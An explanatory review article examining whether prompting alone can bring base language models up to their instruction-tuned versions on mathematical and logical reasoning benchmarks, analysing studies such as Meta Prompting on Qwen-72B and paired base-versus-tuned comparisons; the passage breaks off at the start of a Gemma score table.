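# Can Prompting Alone Make a Base Language Model Score as Well as Its Instruction-Tuned Version on Reasoning Tests?

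## Base models, instruction-tuned models and how their reasoning scores are compared

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each token (a word or a piece of a word) is to come next in a text. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Developers train a base model only to predict the next token. They make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further, on examples, preferences or rewards, to do what users ask. The instruction-tuned model usually scores higher on tests of mathematical and logical reasoning, sometimes by tens of percentage points. Researchers can raise a base model's score without further training by changing only its prompt (the text it receives), and in some comparisons the gap closes completely. How much such a result shows depends on the tuned model, prompt and test used in the comparison.

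### From next-token prediction to answering questions

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and intermediate weights (the network's internal numbers) from every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, on about 5.9 trillion tokens of unlabeled web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that came next a little more probable. Mid-training continues this prediction task on 100 billion selected tokens, with a much larger share of mathematics, code and question answering. A short final stage on long documents completes Olmo 3 Base.

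Mid-training makes the word "base" less precise. The Olmo team deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in this stage, and the 32-billion-parameter model's average on the team's mathematics tests rose from 48.4 to 69.7 before any instruction tuning. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, accept that the data do not sharply separate base models from tuned ones. They distinguish the two by how the data are selected. Pretraining text contains plenty of correct reasoning, but nobody has removed the faulty reasoning, whereas developers choose each example for later training because it fulfils its instruction.

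That later training, called post-training, usually has several parts. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still predicts the next token, but it trains on instructions paired with good responses. Special markers separate the instruction from the response, and only the response tokens count towards the training loss. In preference tuning, each example contains an instruction, a preferred response and a rejected one. A common technique, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

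Reinforcement learning on checkable answers does not require worked solutions. The model generates several attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers can run this after the other two stages or directly on a base model.

### Why a base model can miss a problem without lacking the arithmetic

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) uses a short word problem as an illustration. The task is to find how many students attend a school where 834 students, two-thirds of the total, take music. Dividing 834 by two-thirds gives 1,251.

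A person reads this as a request, but for a base model it is the beginning of a document that could plausibly continue in several ways. A worksheet would continue with the next question. A quiz might continue with a proposed answer and a true-or-false question about it. A textbook might first show a typical mistake, such as 556, which is two-thirds *of* 834, and then explain why it is wrong. A scoring program that looks for one final number will find either none or 556, and will mark the problem as failed. That result doesn't show whether the model could have divided by two-thirds.

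Chan and colleagues found two mistakes included for teaching purposes in an actual pretraining corpus: a demonstration of a common error in supply-and-demand analysis and an incorrect solution to a Bayesian inference problem. They also report anecdotally that base models have recast an answer as material for a true-or-false question. They conclude that a base model's output may not be an attempt at a correct answer. Instruction tuning largely removes this ambiguity because the text after the response marker in its training data always fulfills the request.

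A model can also lose marks by answering before it has worked through the problem. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final number, without intermediate steps, and its score fell from 20.6 to 5.2 per cent. A base model can also get the arithmetic wrong, and a single accuracy figure combines all these failures.

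### The tests, and what counts as a correct answer

Cobbe and colleagues also made GSM8K, the easiest of the common tests. It has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, of which about 1,000 are held back for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, and the solver must work out how many each person gets.

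MATH is harder. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions and set aside 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Each has one final answer, which a program checks by exact match after normalising the notation. The best model of the time scored 6.9 per cent, and a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40 per cent. Most studies now use MATH-500, which *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes as a 500-problem subset covering all the subjects and levels. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) introduced the subset in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, intended as a representative sample of the MATH test set. Both tests now leave little room for improvement, and the largest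 Olmo reasoning model scores 96.2 on MATH.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong high-school students. Hendrycks and colleagues place its problems at the highest level of their difficulty scale. One year's contest has only 30 problems, so each problem changes the score by more than three percentage points.

Tests of logical reasoning vary more in form. In Date Understanding, the model must work out a date from a short description, and in Tracking Shuffled Objects, it must work out who holds what after a series of swaps. Both come from BIG-bench, a large collaborative collection of tasks. BigBenchHard consists of 23 of the harder BIG-bench tasks. ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles in which a handful of clues determine who lives in which house and owns which pet.

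Language models normally pick tokens partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and researchers often estimate it by sampling many answers and averaging. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the usual estimator. Sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

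pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of k-answer subsets that contain no correct answer. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose two of ten sampled answers to the music problem are right. Pass@1 is then 20 per cent, but pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78 per cent. A base model that equals its tuned version at pass@20 may therefore be well behind it at pass@1. As Chen and colleagues point out, pass@k amounts to letting an oracle pick the best of k attempts, and a user with a new problem has no oracle. Majority vote (also called self-consistency) needs no oracle, because it picks the most common final answer among the samples. If all eight wrong answers are 556, majority vote returns 556.

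### What "its tuned version" can mean

Most readers will take a base model's "instruction-tuned version" to mean the model that the developer released for public use. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compare base models with these releases across five model families. A released model is a natural comparison because it is what people actually run, but it has usually gone through several rounds of training on data that outsiders cannot inspect. Munjal and colleagues therefore make no claim about which part of the tuning causes a difference.

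Researchers can also fine-tune the base model themselves on a known dataset. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI base model, on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. With this approach, readers know what the extra training contained, but the resulting model may be far weaker than a commercial release.

An RL-trained counterpart is made from the base model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with no supervised stage in between. Wang and colleagues use one such model, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, as the tuned side of their comparison. For Alibaba's Qwen3-14B base model, they trained their own counterpart on MATH problems.

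Reasoning scores can differ widely between these models, as they do for Olmo 3, so a base model that matches one may not match the others. Olmo 3's developers released two fully post-trained versions of its 7-billion-parameter base model: Instruct, which gives short, direct answers, and Think, which writes a long reasoning trace before answering. Ettinger and colleagues tested both after every stage of post-training, with no examples in the prompt and a limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer. The table gives their scores in per cent.

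| Test | Instruct, after SFT | Instruct, after DPO | Instruct, after RL | Think, after SFT | Think, after DPO | Think, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| BigBenchHard | 51.0 | 69.3 | 71.2 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 86.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 18.0 | 28.4 | 32.9 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |

Olmo 3 7B has several tuned versions, whose MATH scores range from 65 to 95 per cent. More tuning does not always raise the score. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the first Instruct stage starts from the weights of the first Think stage and continues training on examples without reasoning traces. This lowers the MATH score from 94.4 to 65.1 per cent, presumably because the answers become much shorter.

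Wang and colleagues report that the plain base model scores 42 per cent on MATH-500. Starting its answer with two fixed tokens raises the score to 78 per cent, enough to catch up with its RL-trained counterpart, RL-Zero, at 75 per cent. That is still about 9 points below Instruct and 17 below Think, though the comparison is slightly loose because the scores come from two laboratories' versions of the test.

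### Methods that change only the input

An input-only method changes the text that a model receives and leaves its weights and its sampling procedure alone. The main ones are:

- an instruction to reason step by step;
- a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt, which shows several solved examples, working included, before the question (a zero-shot prompt shows none);
- a template, meaning the fixed text around the question, such as "Question:" and "Answer:" or the role markers of a chat;
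- a structured prompt, which lays out the form that a solution should take without solving any particular problem;
- a fixed opening, or prefill: the first tokens of the answer, which the experimenter supplies and the model continues.

In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues found that their models did *worse* on MATH when they generated a solution before the answer, so it was not obvious that writing out steps would help at all. In 2022 Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced few-shot chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote eight solved examples by hand and put them before each question. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary prompt would give only the answer, 11, but theirs first shows the working, 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11. The model is then asked about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses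 20 and buys six more. It answered 27 after the ordinary example and 9, the correct answer, after the example with working.

Such prompts raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google base model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent. Models well below 100 billion parameters gained nothing at the time; they wrote fluent but illogical steps. To check whether the extra length alone was responsible, Wei and colleagues had the models write a row of dots in place of the steps, or write the steps after the answer. In both cases the score was about the same as without such prompts.

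Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the examples and added one sentence, "Let's think step by step". This raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent. That model was already instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't show what a base model can do, though people often cite it as if it did. PaLM, a base model, improved about as much, from 12.5 to 43.0 per cent. The sentence also improved text-davinci-002's logical reasoning, from 49.3 to 67.5 per cent on Date Understanding and from 31.3 to 52.4 per cent on Tracking Shuffled Objects.

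Kojima and colleagues put the question after "Q:" and "Let's think step by step" after "A:", so their instruction was already the fixed first line of the answer. This placement matters for what counts as input. An instruction-tuned model's chat format uses markers to separate the user's text from the response. A base model has had little or no training on such markers. It receives one string of tokens, and the prompt is all the text the experimenter supplies.

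Wang and colleagues put this as a factorisation. With x for the prompt, c for the opening and y for the rest of the answer,

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c).

Normally the model generates both c and y. If an experimenter supplies c, the first factor no longer matters and the second is unchanged. The second factor is exactly what the model would compute for a longer prompt consisting of x followed by c. However, the experimenter must use the same opening for every problem in the test, because an opening written for one problem could contain part of its solution, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that partial solutions raise scores.

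Other techniques also leave the weights unchanged but fall outside the definition, including some that change the sampling. Chain-of-thought decoding, for example, tries several likely first tokens for each problem and completes each one. It resembles the fixed opening, but it gives the model several attempts and a different start for each problem. Munjal and colleagues used it for their base models and ordinary repeated sampling for the tuned ones, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of the text. Majority voting also counts as a change of sampling when only one side of a comparison uses it, and its effect can be large. It raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 43.0 to 70.1 per cent.

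Activation steering changes the numbers inside the network while it runs, so it alters the model rather than its input. Using a second model adds ability from outside. For example, Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate verifier to rank 100 candidate solutions per problem, and the gain was roughly what they would have expected from a model 30 times as large. All of these methods can reveal something about a base model, but they don't show what changing the text achieves by itself.

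### How much of the gap a method closes

Since base and tuned models start from different levels in every study, a gain in points is hard to compare across studies. The recovery rate expresses it as a share of the gap:

R = (prompted base − plain base) / (tuned − plain base).

If the plain base model scores 40 per cent, the same model with a better prompt scores 58, and the tuned model scores 70, the method has recovered 18 of the 30 points, so R is 60 per cent. R exceeds 100 per cent when the prompted base model outscores the tuned one, and it is negative when the prompt lowers the base model's score. When the original gap is only two or three points, R means very little, because sampling noise can move it from 0 to 100 per cent. Any error in the plain base score also affects R, because that score appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

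R also depends on which tuned model is used for comparison. In the Olmo 3 results, the same two fixed tokens recover about 109 per cent of the gap to RL-Zero, 79 per cent of the gap to Instruct and 68 per cent of the gap to Think.

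## The Meta Prompting result: a structured prompt on an untuned 72-billion-parameter model

Qwen-72B is a 72-billion-parameter base model that Alibaba trained on more than three trillion tokens. In *Meta Prompting for AI Systems*, Zhang, Yuan and Yao (2023) gave it a short structured prompt with no solved examples, and it solved 46.3 per cent of the MATH test. A version fine-tuned on mathematics problems with worked solutions had solved 41.7 per cent. On these figures, prompting improved the model's score more than fine-tuning did. But the result depends heavily on which tuned model is used for comparison, and Alibaba's own chat version appears to score lower than the base model does with ordinary few-shot prompts.

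### What the prompt contains

Zhang and colleagues use "meta prompt" to mean a structured prompt for a whole category of problems. They contrast it with a few-shot prompt, using quadratic equations as the example. The few-shot prompt contains a worked solution to 3x² + 4x − 5 = 0, including the discriminant (76) and the two roots, followed by another equation. The meta prompt lists only the steps: identify the coefficients, compute the discriminant, and apply the quadratic formula.

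The prompt for MATH has to be more general, because the test covers seven subjects. It has a slot for the problem, followed by a layout for the solution:

- an opening, "Let's think step by step";
- the reasoning, in clear and logical steps;
- the final answer in a box, written in the typesetting language LaTeX;
- a closing sentence that begins "The answer is" and repeats the answer.

The GSM8K version uses a similar layout in JSON, a format for labelled data fields. Neither prompt contains any mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a much longer meta prompt for complex problems, with headings for preliminary facts, hints, sub-questions and Python code, but did not use it for the Qwen tests.

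The prompt opens with the sentence that Kojima and colleagues used, and it puts the answer in a box so that a grading program can find it. The layout may also establish what kind of document the base model is continuing. Zhang and colleagues offer a similar interpretation of their result, that a large enough base model can follow instructions if the prompt is right.

### Letting a model edit the prompt

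A person or a language model can write a meta prompt. In Recursive Meta Prompting, one model (the proposer) receives a task and a second prompt with instructions for writing or improving prompts. These instructions can be to shorten a prompt while keeping its purpose, or to add more multi-step reasoning. The proposer returns an edit, and a validator checks that the edited prompt still has the required fields. The system must repair or reject an invalid edit. It logs and applies a valid one, and the cycle can then repeat. Another model, the executor, uses the finished prompt to solve the task.

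Zhang and colleagues describe Meta Prompting with category theory, the mathematics of structures and the mappings between them. They assume that Meta Prompting is a functor M, so M(g ∘ f) = M(g) ∘ M(f). This means that changing a task in two steps has the same effect on the prompt as making the two matching prompt changes in sequence. The formalism does not guarantee that a model will follow the combined prompt or answer correctly, or that repeated editing of the prompt will ever stop or raise accuracy.

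Zhang and colleagues state these limits in the revised text, but they made bolder claims in earlier versions. In the earlier abstract, they described the method as grounded in type theory and category theory, reported that the prompted base model had beaten both its fine-tuned counterpart and the initial version of GPT-4, and wrote of a "transformative impact" on AI problem-solving. In the current text, they call the connection with type theory an analogy unless a formal grammar or validator enforces the layout. They also treat accuracy as something to measure in the running system, not as a consequence of the mathematics.

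The Qwen experiment did not test the editing loop. It used one fixed prompt for every problem in a test.

### The scores

Zhang and colleagues tested two base models, Qwen-14B and Qwen-72B, on the 5,000 test problems in MATH and the 1,319 in GSM8K. The models had no code interpreter and wrote one answer per problem, with fixed decoding settings. A rule-based program graded the answers using SymPy, a Python algebra library that can identify equal expressions even when they are written differently.

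With the meta prompt, Qwen-72B scored 46.3 per cent on MATH, compared with 35.2 per cent with ordinary few-shot chain-of-thought prompts. That is a gain of 11.1 points, or about 555 problems. The other gains were much smaller. Qwen-72B rose 4.6 points on GSM8K, from 78.9 to 83.5 per cent. Qwen-14B rose 4.1 points on MATH, from 24.8 to 28.9 per cent, and 3.5 points on GSM8K, from 61.3 to 64.8 per cent.

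The paper also reports a perfect score on the Game of 24, a puzzle where four numbers must be combined to make 24, but in that test GPT-4 wrote a Python program that solved the 1,362 puzzles.

### Which tuned model did it beat?

The fine-tuned counterpart on MATH was Qwen-72B-MetaMathQA, which scored 41.7 per cent. This figure very probably comes from *Augmenting Math Word Problems via Iterative Question Composing* (2024), in which Liu, Zhang and colleagues report the same score for a model they trained and tested themselves. That paper and the Meta Prompting paper have two authors in common.

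*MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the training data, MetaMathQA. The team started from the roughly 15,000 training problems in GSM8K and MATH and used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, to rephrase questions and write new solutions. Some of the new questions gave the answer and asked for a number missing from the problem. After the team discarded solutions with wrong answers, 395,000 examples remained.

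So the counterpart was a base model trained narrowly for these two tests rather than a general assistant, and that training ought to have given it an advantage. But GPT-3.5-Turbo was a weak teacher for Qwen-72B. Yu and colleagues list its MATH score as 34.1 per cent, about what Qwen-72B already scored with ordinary few-shot prompts. Filtering removed the wrong answers but could not add solutions to problems that GPT-3.5-Turbo never solved.

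Qwen-72B scored higher on MATH, at 45.0 per cent, after training on MMIQC than after training on MetaMathQA. Liu and colleagues built MMIQC by combining part of MetaMathQA with problems that GPT-4 composed and 1.2 million question-and-answer pairs from the website Mathematics Stack Exchange. The Meta Prompting comparison does not include the MMIQC model. The prompted base model still scores higher than the MMIQC model, but only by 1.3 points, which is close to what sampling error alone could produce. If the few-shot score of 35.2 represents the plain base model, the recovery rate is 171 per cent against the MetaMathQA model and 113 per cent against the MMIQC model.

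Zhang and colleagues do not include Qwen-72B-Chat, Alibaba's own tuned version of Qwen-72B, in their comparison. Alibaba Cloud's model card for *Qwen-72B-Chat* reports 76.4 per cent on GSM8K with no examples in the prompt and 75.7 with eight, both below the base model's 78.9. The card has no MATH score, but *ChatGLM-Math* (2024) lists the chat model at 31.8 per cent, also below the base model's 35.2. The two MATH figures come from different laboratories, so the 3.4-point difference could easily reflect the test procedure.

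| Qwen-72B version | MATH | GSM8K | Who reports the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, few-shot chain of thought | 35.2 | 78.9 | Zhang and colleagues, from Alibaba's results |
| Base, meta prompt | 46.3 | 83.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Chat | 31.8 | 76.4 | *ChatGLM-Math* (MATH), Alibaba Cloud (GSM8K) |
| Fine-tuned on MetaMathQA | 41.7 | – | Liu and colleagues |
| Fine-tuned on MMIQC | 45.0 | – | Liu and colleagues |

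The smaller Qwen models allow a cleaner check, because the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) gives scores for both their base and chat versions with four examples in the prompt. On GSM8K the chat version scored lower at both sizes, with 44.1 per cent against the base version's 54.0 at 7 billion parameters and 57.7 against 60.1 at 14 billion. On MATH it scored slightly lower at the smaller size (12.0 against 13.4) and slightly higher at the larger (27.6 against 25.1).

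Alibaba's chat tuning at that time therefore seems to have improved mathematics scores little, and sometimes to have lowered them. For Qwen-72B, there was probably no gap between the base and chat models for a prompt to close. The recovery rate is meaningless here because its denominator is negative. The meta prompt put the base model ahead of the chat model by about 14 points on MATH and 7 on GSM8K, but nobody in these comparisons gave the same prompt to the chat model or the MetaMathQA model. Liu and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models with a one-line request to solve the problem and put the answer at the end.

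### The other comparison rows

The tuned models in the GSM8K comparison, WizardMath-70B (81.6 per cent) and MetaMath-70B (82.3), are fine-tuned from Llama, not Qwen. Llama-2-70B, the base model behind MetaMath-70B, scores only 56.8 per cent on GSM8K, so fine-tuning added 25.5 points. The meta prompt added 4.6 points to Qwen, which started 22 points above Llama-2-70B, and put it 1.2 points, or about 16 problems, ahead of MetaMath-70B. The revised *WizardMath* (2023) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama version that scores higher still, 10.5 points above MetaMath-70B.

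The GPT-4 comparison is accurate but narrow. On MATH, the prompted Qwen-72B scored 46.3 per cent and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 42.5. On GSM8K, that version of GPT-4 was well ahead, scoring 92.0 per cent in Yu and colleagues' table to the prompted Qwen-72B's 83.5. Base models have since passed 46.3 per cent on MATH with ordinary few-shot prompts, and the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) lists one at 66.8.

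Qwen-72B was also an unusually favourable case, because fine-tuning on MetaMathQA improved it relatively little. In the figures that Liu and colleagues collected, this fine-tuning raised Qwen-72B's MATH score by 6.5 points, but it raised the score of DeepSeek-67B, a base model of similar size, by 18.1 points, from 18.7 to 36.8 per cent. A prompt that added 11.1 points was therefore more than enough for Qwen-72B to match its fine-tuned version, but the same gain would have left DeepSeek-67B 7 points behind its own.

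### How much of the gain comes from structure?

The few-shot prompts behind the 35.2 per cent score already contained worked solutions, so Qwen-72B was writing out its reasoning even without a meta prompt. Chain of thought by itself therefore cannot explain the 11.1-point gain, at least not in the way it explained PaLM's.

The improvement could still have several sources. The layout may have helped the model organise its solutions. Removing the examples may also have helped, since a base model tends to imitate the examples in its prompt, including their length and style, and short ones could lead it to skip steps. Asking for the answer in a box and again in a closing sentence probably made it easier for the grading program to find. The grading program was also different. Liu and colleagues attribute the 35.2 per cent to Alibaba's technical report, so the scores before and after the change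 come from different laboratories.

Zhang and colleagues did not separate these effects. To do so, they would have needed to run Qwen-72B with "Let's think step by step" alone, then add the boxed answer, then the rest of the layout, and grade every run, including the few-shot one, with the same program. Without that experiment, structure could account for most of the 11.1 points or almost none.

Qwen-14B gained only 4.1 points on MATH with the same change of prompt and grading program. If more lenient grading explained the larger model's whole gain, the smaller one should probably have gained more. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* also gives few-shot scores for Qwen-14B within about a point of Alibaba's on both tests, which suggests that laboratories' results did not differ much with ordinary prompts. On GSM8K, where every answer is a plain number and notation matters little, the two models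 gained 3.5 and 4.6 points. These figures roughly suggest that the whole change typically adds about four points, and that something else raised the larger model's score on MATH. The larger model may have been better at following a written layout.

Kojima's sentence alone is a less likely explanation, because on GSM8K it helped PaLM less than few-shot examples did, while Qwen-72B scored higher with a prompt that had no examples than with a few-shot prompt. Either the rest of the prompt's layout matters, or Qwen-72B had learned during pretraining to follow written instructions better than PaLM had.

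The comparison with the fine-tuned model is more reliable than the comparison with the few-shot score, because Liu and colleagues also used a rule-based grader with SymPy and tested without examples. Differences in grading are therefore less likely to explain the 4.6-point lead over the MetaMathQA model, although the two models still received different prompts.

### Automated prompt search

Recursive Meta Prompting is one of many methods that use a language model to search for better prompts. A typical search tries a prompt on a set of problems, shows a model the scores or failed attempts, asks it for revisions and keeps the best ones. The result counts as an input-only method if the same prompt is used for the whole test, for the same reason that a fixed opening has to be the same for every problem.

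The model that writes the prompts usually has to be tuned. Zhang and colleagues say that their recursive method presupposes a model aligned well enough to understand the task and how to carry it out. The finished prompt could still be used on a base model, but studies of prompt search have often used tuned models both to write the prompts and to answer them. In GEPA, a method that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model rewrites the prompt based on records of earlier attempts. They tested it on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 mini, which were both already post-trained.

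An earlier prompt search, *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), did include a base model, Google's PaLM 2-L. The model scored 71.8 per cent on GSM8K when its answers began with "Let's think step by step". It scored 80.2 per cent with the best sentence the search found, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step".

So prompt search can raise even a base model's score several points above what a standard prompt gets. But gains on tuned models, such as those in the GEPA experiments, raise the score that a base model has to reach. To learn whether prompt search narrows the gap, researchers would have to run it on a base model and its tuned version with the same search budget, then compare the scores from the best prompt for each.

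## Paired scores of base and tuned models across model families

Qwen-72B is a single model, and its chat version was unusually weak at mathematics. Munjal and colleagues compared eight base models with their released tuned versions, and in many of the comparisons the base model scored as well or better. But developers report that, with one answer per problem, recent tuned models often lead their base models by 10 to 50 percentage points, even when the base model is given solved examples first. Much of this disagreement probably comes from how Munjal and colleagues sampled and prompted the base and tuned models.

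### Eight pairs, twenty attempts per problem

The 16 models range from 0.6 billion parameters (Qwen3-0.6B) to 1 trillion (Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI). Munjal and colleagues scored them by pass@20, meaning a model gets credit for a problem if any of its 20 answers is right. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Model | GSM8K, zero-shot: base | tuned | GSM8K, 8-shot: base | tuned | MATH-500: base | tuned |
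|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 75.0 | 78.0 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 90.1 | 72.0 | 86.2 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 | 29.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 | 85.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 | 52.6 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 | 89.8 | 95.2 |
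| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

On GSM8K without examples in the prompt, the base model outscores its tuned version in seven of the eight comparisons, by as much as 32.7 points for Llama3-70B. With eight solved examples, each type of model scores higher in four comparisons, and no gap exceeds 7.4 points. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models depend on examples, while base models reason well without them.

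On MATH-500, tuning greatly improves the scores of some of the small models. Llama3-3B rises from 29.0 to 67.2 per cent and SmolLM-3B from 72.0 to 86.2, but the much larger Kimi K2 gains only 0.4 points. Munjal and colleagues infer that tuning helps less as models get larger because large base models can already do much of the reasoning that the test requires.

The trend is less regular than that summary suggests. The smallest pair, Qwen3-0.6B, has a gap of only 3 points. In the Llama family the gap does shrink, from 38.2 points to 7.2, but partly because the tuned score falls from 67.2 per cent at 3 billion parameters to 59.8 at 70 billion. Meta's much larger tuned model is unlikely to be worse at mathematics, so something in the test procedure may have lowered its score.

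### Why the procedure favoured the base models

Munjal and colleagues sampled base and tuned models differently. They used chain-of-thought decoding for base models, starting from each of the 20 most likely first tokens, which guarantees 20 different beginnings. For tuned models, they drew 20 ordinary samples at a temperature of 0.05.

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Sampling at temperature T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.05 the power is 20, so a token half as likely as the most likely one becomes about a million times less likely than it. The 20 answers will therefore be nearly identical, though long answers can still diverge where two tokens are almost equally likely.

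This matters because varied attempts raise a model's pass@20 score. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in five and its attempts are independent, at least one of 20 will succeed 98.8 per cent of the time. If the 20 attempts are near-copies, the last 19 add almost nothing to the chance of success. In effect, the study compares a base model's best answer out of 20 with something close to a tuned model's single answer. Pass@20 also doesn't show how often the base model is right on a single attempt.

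The metric could also explain why four of the eight base models do worse on GSM8K with eight examples than with none. Qwen3-8B, for example, drops from 97.7 to 93.0 per cent. Examples push a model towards one style of answer, which could easily reduce the variety that raises pass@20 scores.

A separate problem is that the required answer format probably lowered the largest tuned models' zero-shot scores. The tuned Qwen3-0.6B solves 84.8 per cent of GSM8K without examples, while Kimi K2, with more than a thousand times as many parameters, solves 67.6. The five largest tuned models all score between 58 and 70 per cent, even though they come from four developers. With eight examples they all score above 91, so they can evidently do grade-school arithmetic. Munjal and colleagues told the tuned models to put their reasoning and answer into a JSON object, and the examples may simply have shown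 them what kind of answer the grading program would accept. The base models had no such requirement, because a small language model extracted the answer from whatever they wrote.

A comparison with Alibaba's figures supports this explanation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the tuned Qwen3-8B 87.4 per cent on MATH-500 when it answers directly and 97.4 in thinking mode, where it writes a long reasoning trace first. Munjal and colleagues report 73.4 per cent for the same model with 20 attempts, or 83.0 with a second grading program. More attempts alone cannot lower a score, so something else must have differed, possibly the JSON prompt or the limit on answer length, which was 8,192 tokens in their study and 32,768 in Alibaba's.

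Munjal and colleagues concede much of this. They say they wanted to test whether the usual ranking holds when base models get a stronger sampling strategy, and they leave testing the tuned models with the same sampling to future work. They also accept that other prompts, temperatures or token limits could change some of their findings, and that the results may not hold for other tests or tuning recipes. The GSM8K results with eight examples are the most informative part of the comparison, because the examples largely remove the format problem. Even there, the base models still had the advantage of more varied attempts, and most scores are so close to 100 per cent that a real difference would be hard to see.

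### The clinical and perturbed tests

MedCalc tests clinical calculation with more than 1,000 tasks of 55 types, such as working out a drug dose or a patient's risk score. Munjal and colleagues included it to see whether tuning also helps in a less familiar domain. Without worked examples, the base model leads in six of eight pairs. Kimi K2's base version scores 76.2 per cent and its tuned version 70.1, while for Llama3-70B the scores are 51.7 and 44.9. With one worked example, the base model leads in seven pairs, and the lead of Kimi K2's base version grows to 14.6 points.

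Some of the base results look like copying errors. The zero-shot rows for SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, two models from different developers, agree to two decimal places in six of the seven task categories, with overall scores of 61.89 and 62.08. Llama3-3B was the weakest base model on GSM8K, yet in this row it scores 10 points higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so the row may belong to SmolLM-3B. Qwen3-8B's zero-shot row is also identical to Qwen3-0.6B's one-example row.

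In a third MedCalc setting, the prompt does not ask for step-by-step reasoning. All eight base models have exactly the same scores here as in the zero-shot setting, so Munjal and colleagues apparently used one set of base results for both. The tuned models' scores do change, and Kimi K2's falls from 70.1 to 38.0 per cent. The very large base-model leads in this setting therefore probably come from comparing scores obtained with different prompts.

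The base model still leads in four of the five pairs that have no suspect zero-shot row. The category scores suggest that guessing helps the base models. They lead in all eight pairs on risk and diagnosis tasks, but tuned models win three of the eight on laboratory values and three on dates. Clinical risk scores and diagnostic criteria often produce small whole numbers, which a model can hit by luck in 20 varied attempts. A date or a laboratory value is much harder to guess. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B solves 93.3 per cent of the diagnosis tasks but only 5.0 per cent of the date tasks, which looks more like successful guessing than clinical skill.

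The other unfamiliar test, Math-Perturb Hard, has 279 competition problems that its creators altered so that a memorised solution pattern no longer works. The tuned version of Kimi K2 scores 94.2 per cent on MATH-500 but 76.3 on this set, and the tuned Llama3-70B drops from 59.8 to 22.2. Munjal and colleagues take the drops as a sign that the gains from tuning are brittle. But they report only the tuned models' scores on the altered problems, so the base models might have fallen just as far. The altered problems may also be harder than MATH-500 for anyone.

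### Developers' scores with one answer per problem

Developers usually test a base model with solved examples in the prompt and a tuned model without them. The comparison is still useful here because the base score already includes the benefit of few-shot chain-of-thought prompting. The remaining gap shows how far this ordinary prompting method falls short of tuning.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), from Google DeepMind, has the most complete set of pairs. The base models' prompts included eight worked examples for GSM8K, four for MATH and a few for BigBenchHard. The tuned models answered MATH with no examples. Each cell gives the base score, then the tuned score, in per cent.

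| Model | GSM8K | MATH | BigBenchHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 25.0 → 62.6 | 16.4 → 27.2 | 42.4 → 41.4 |
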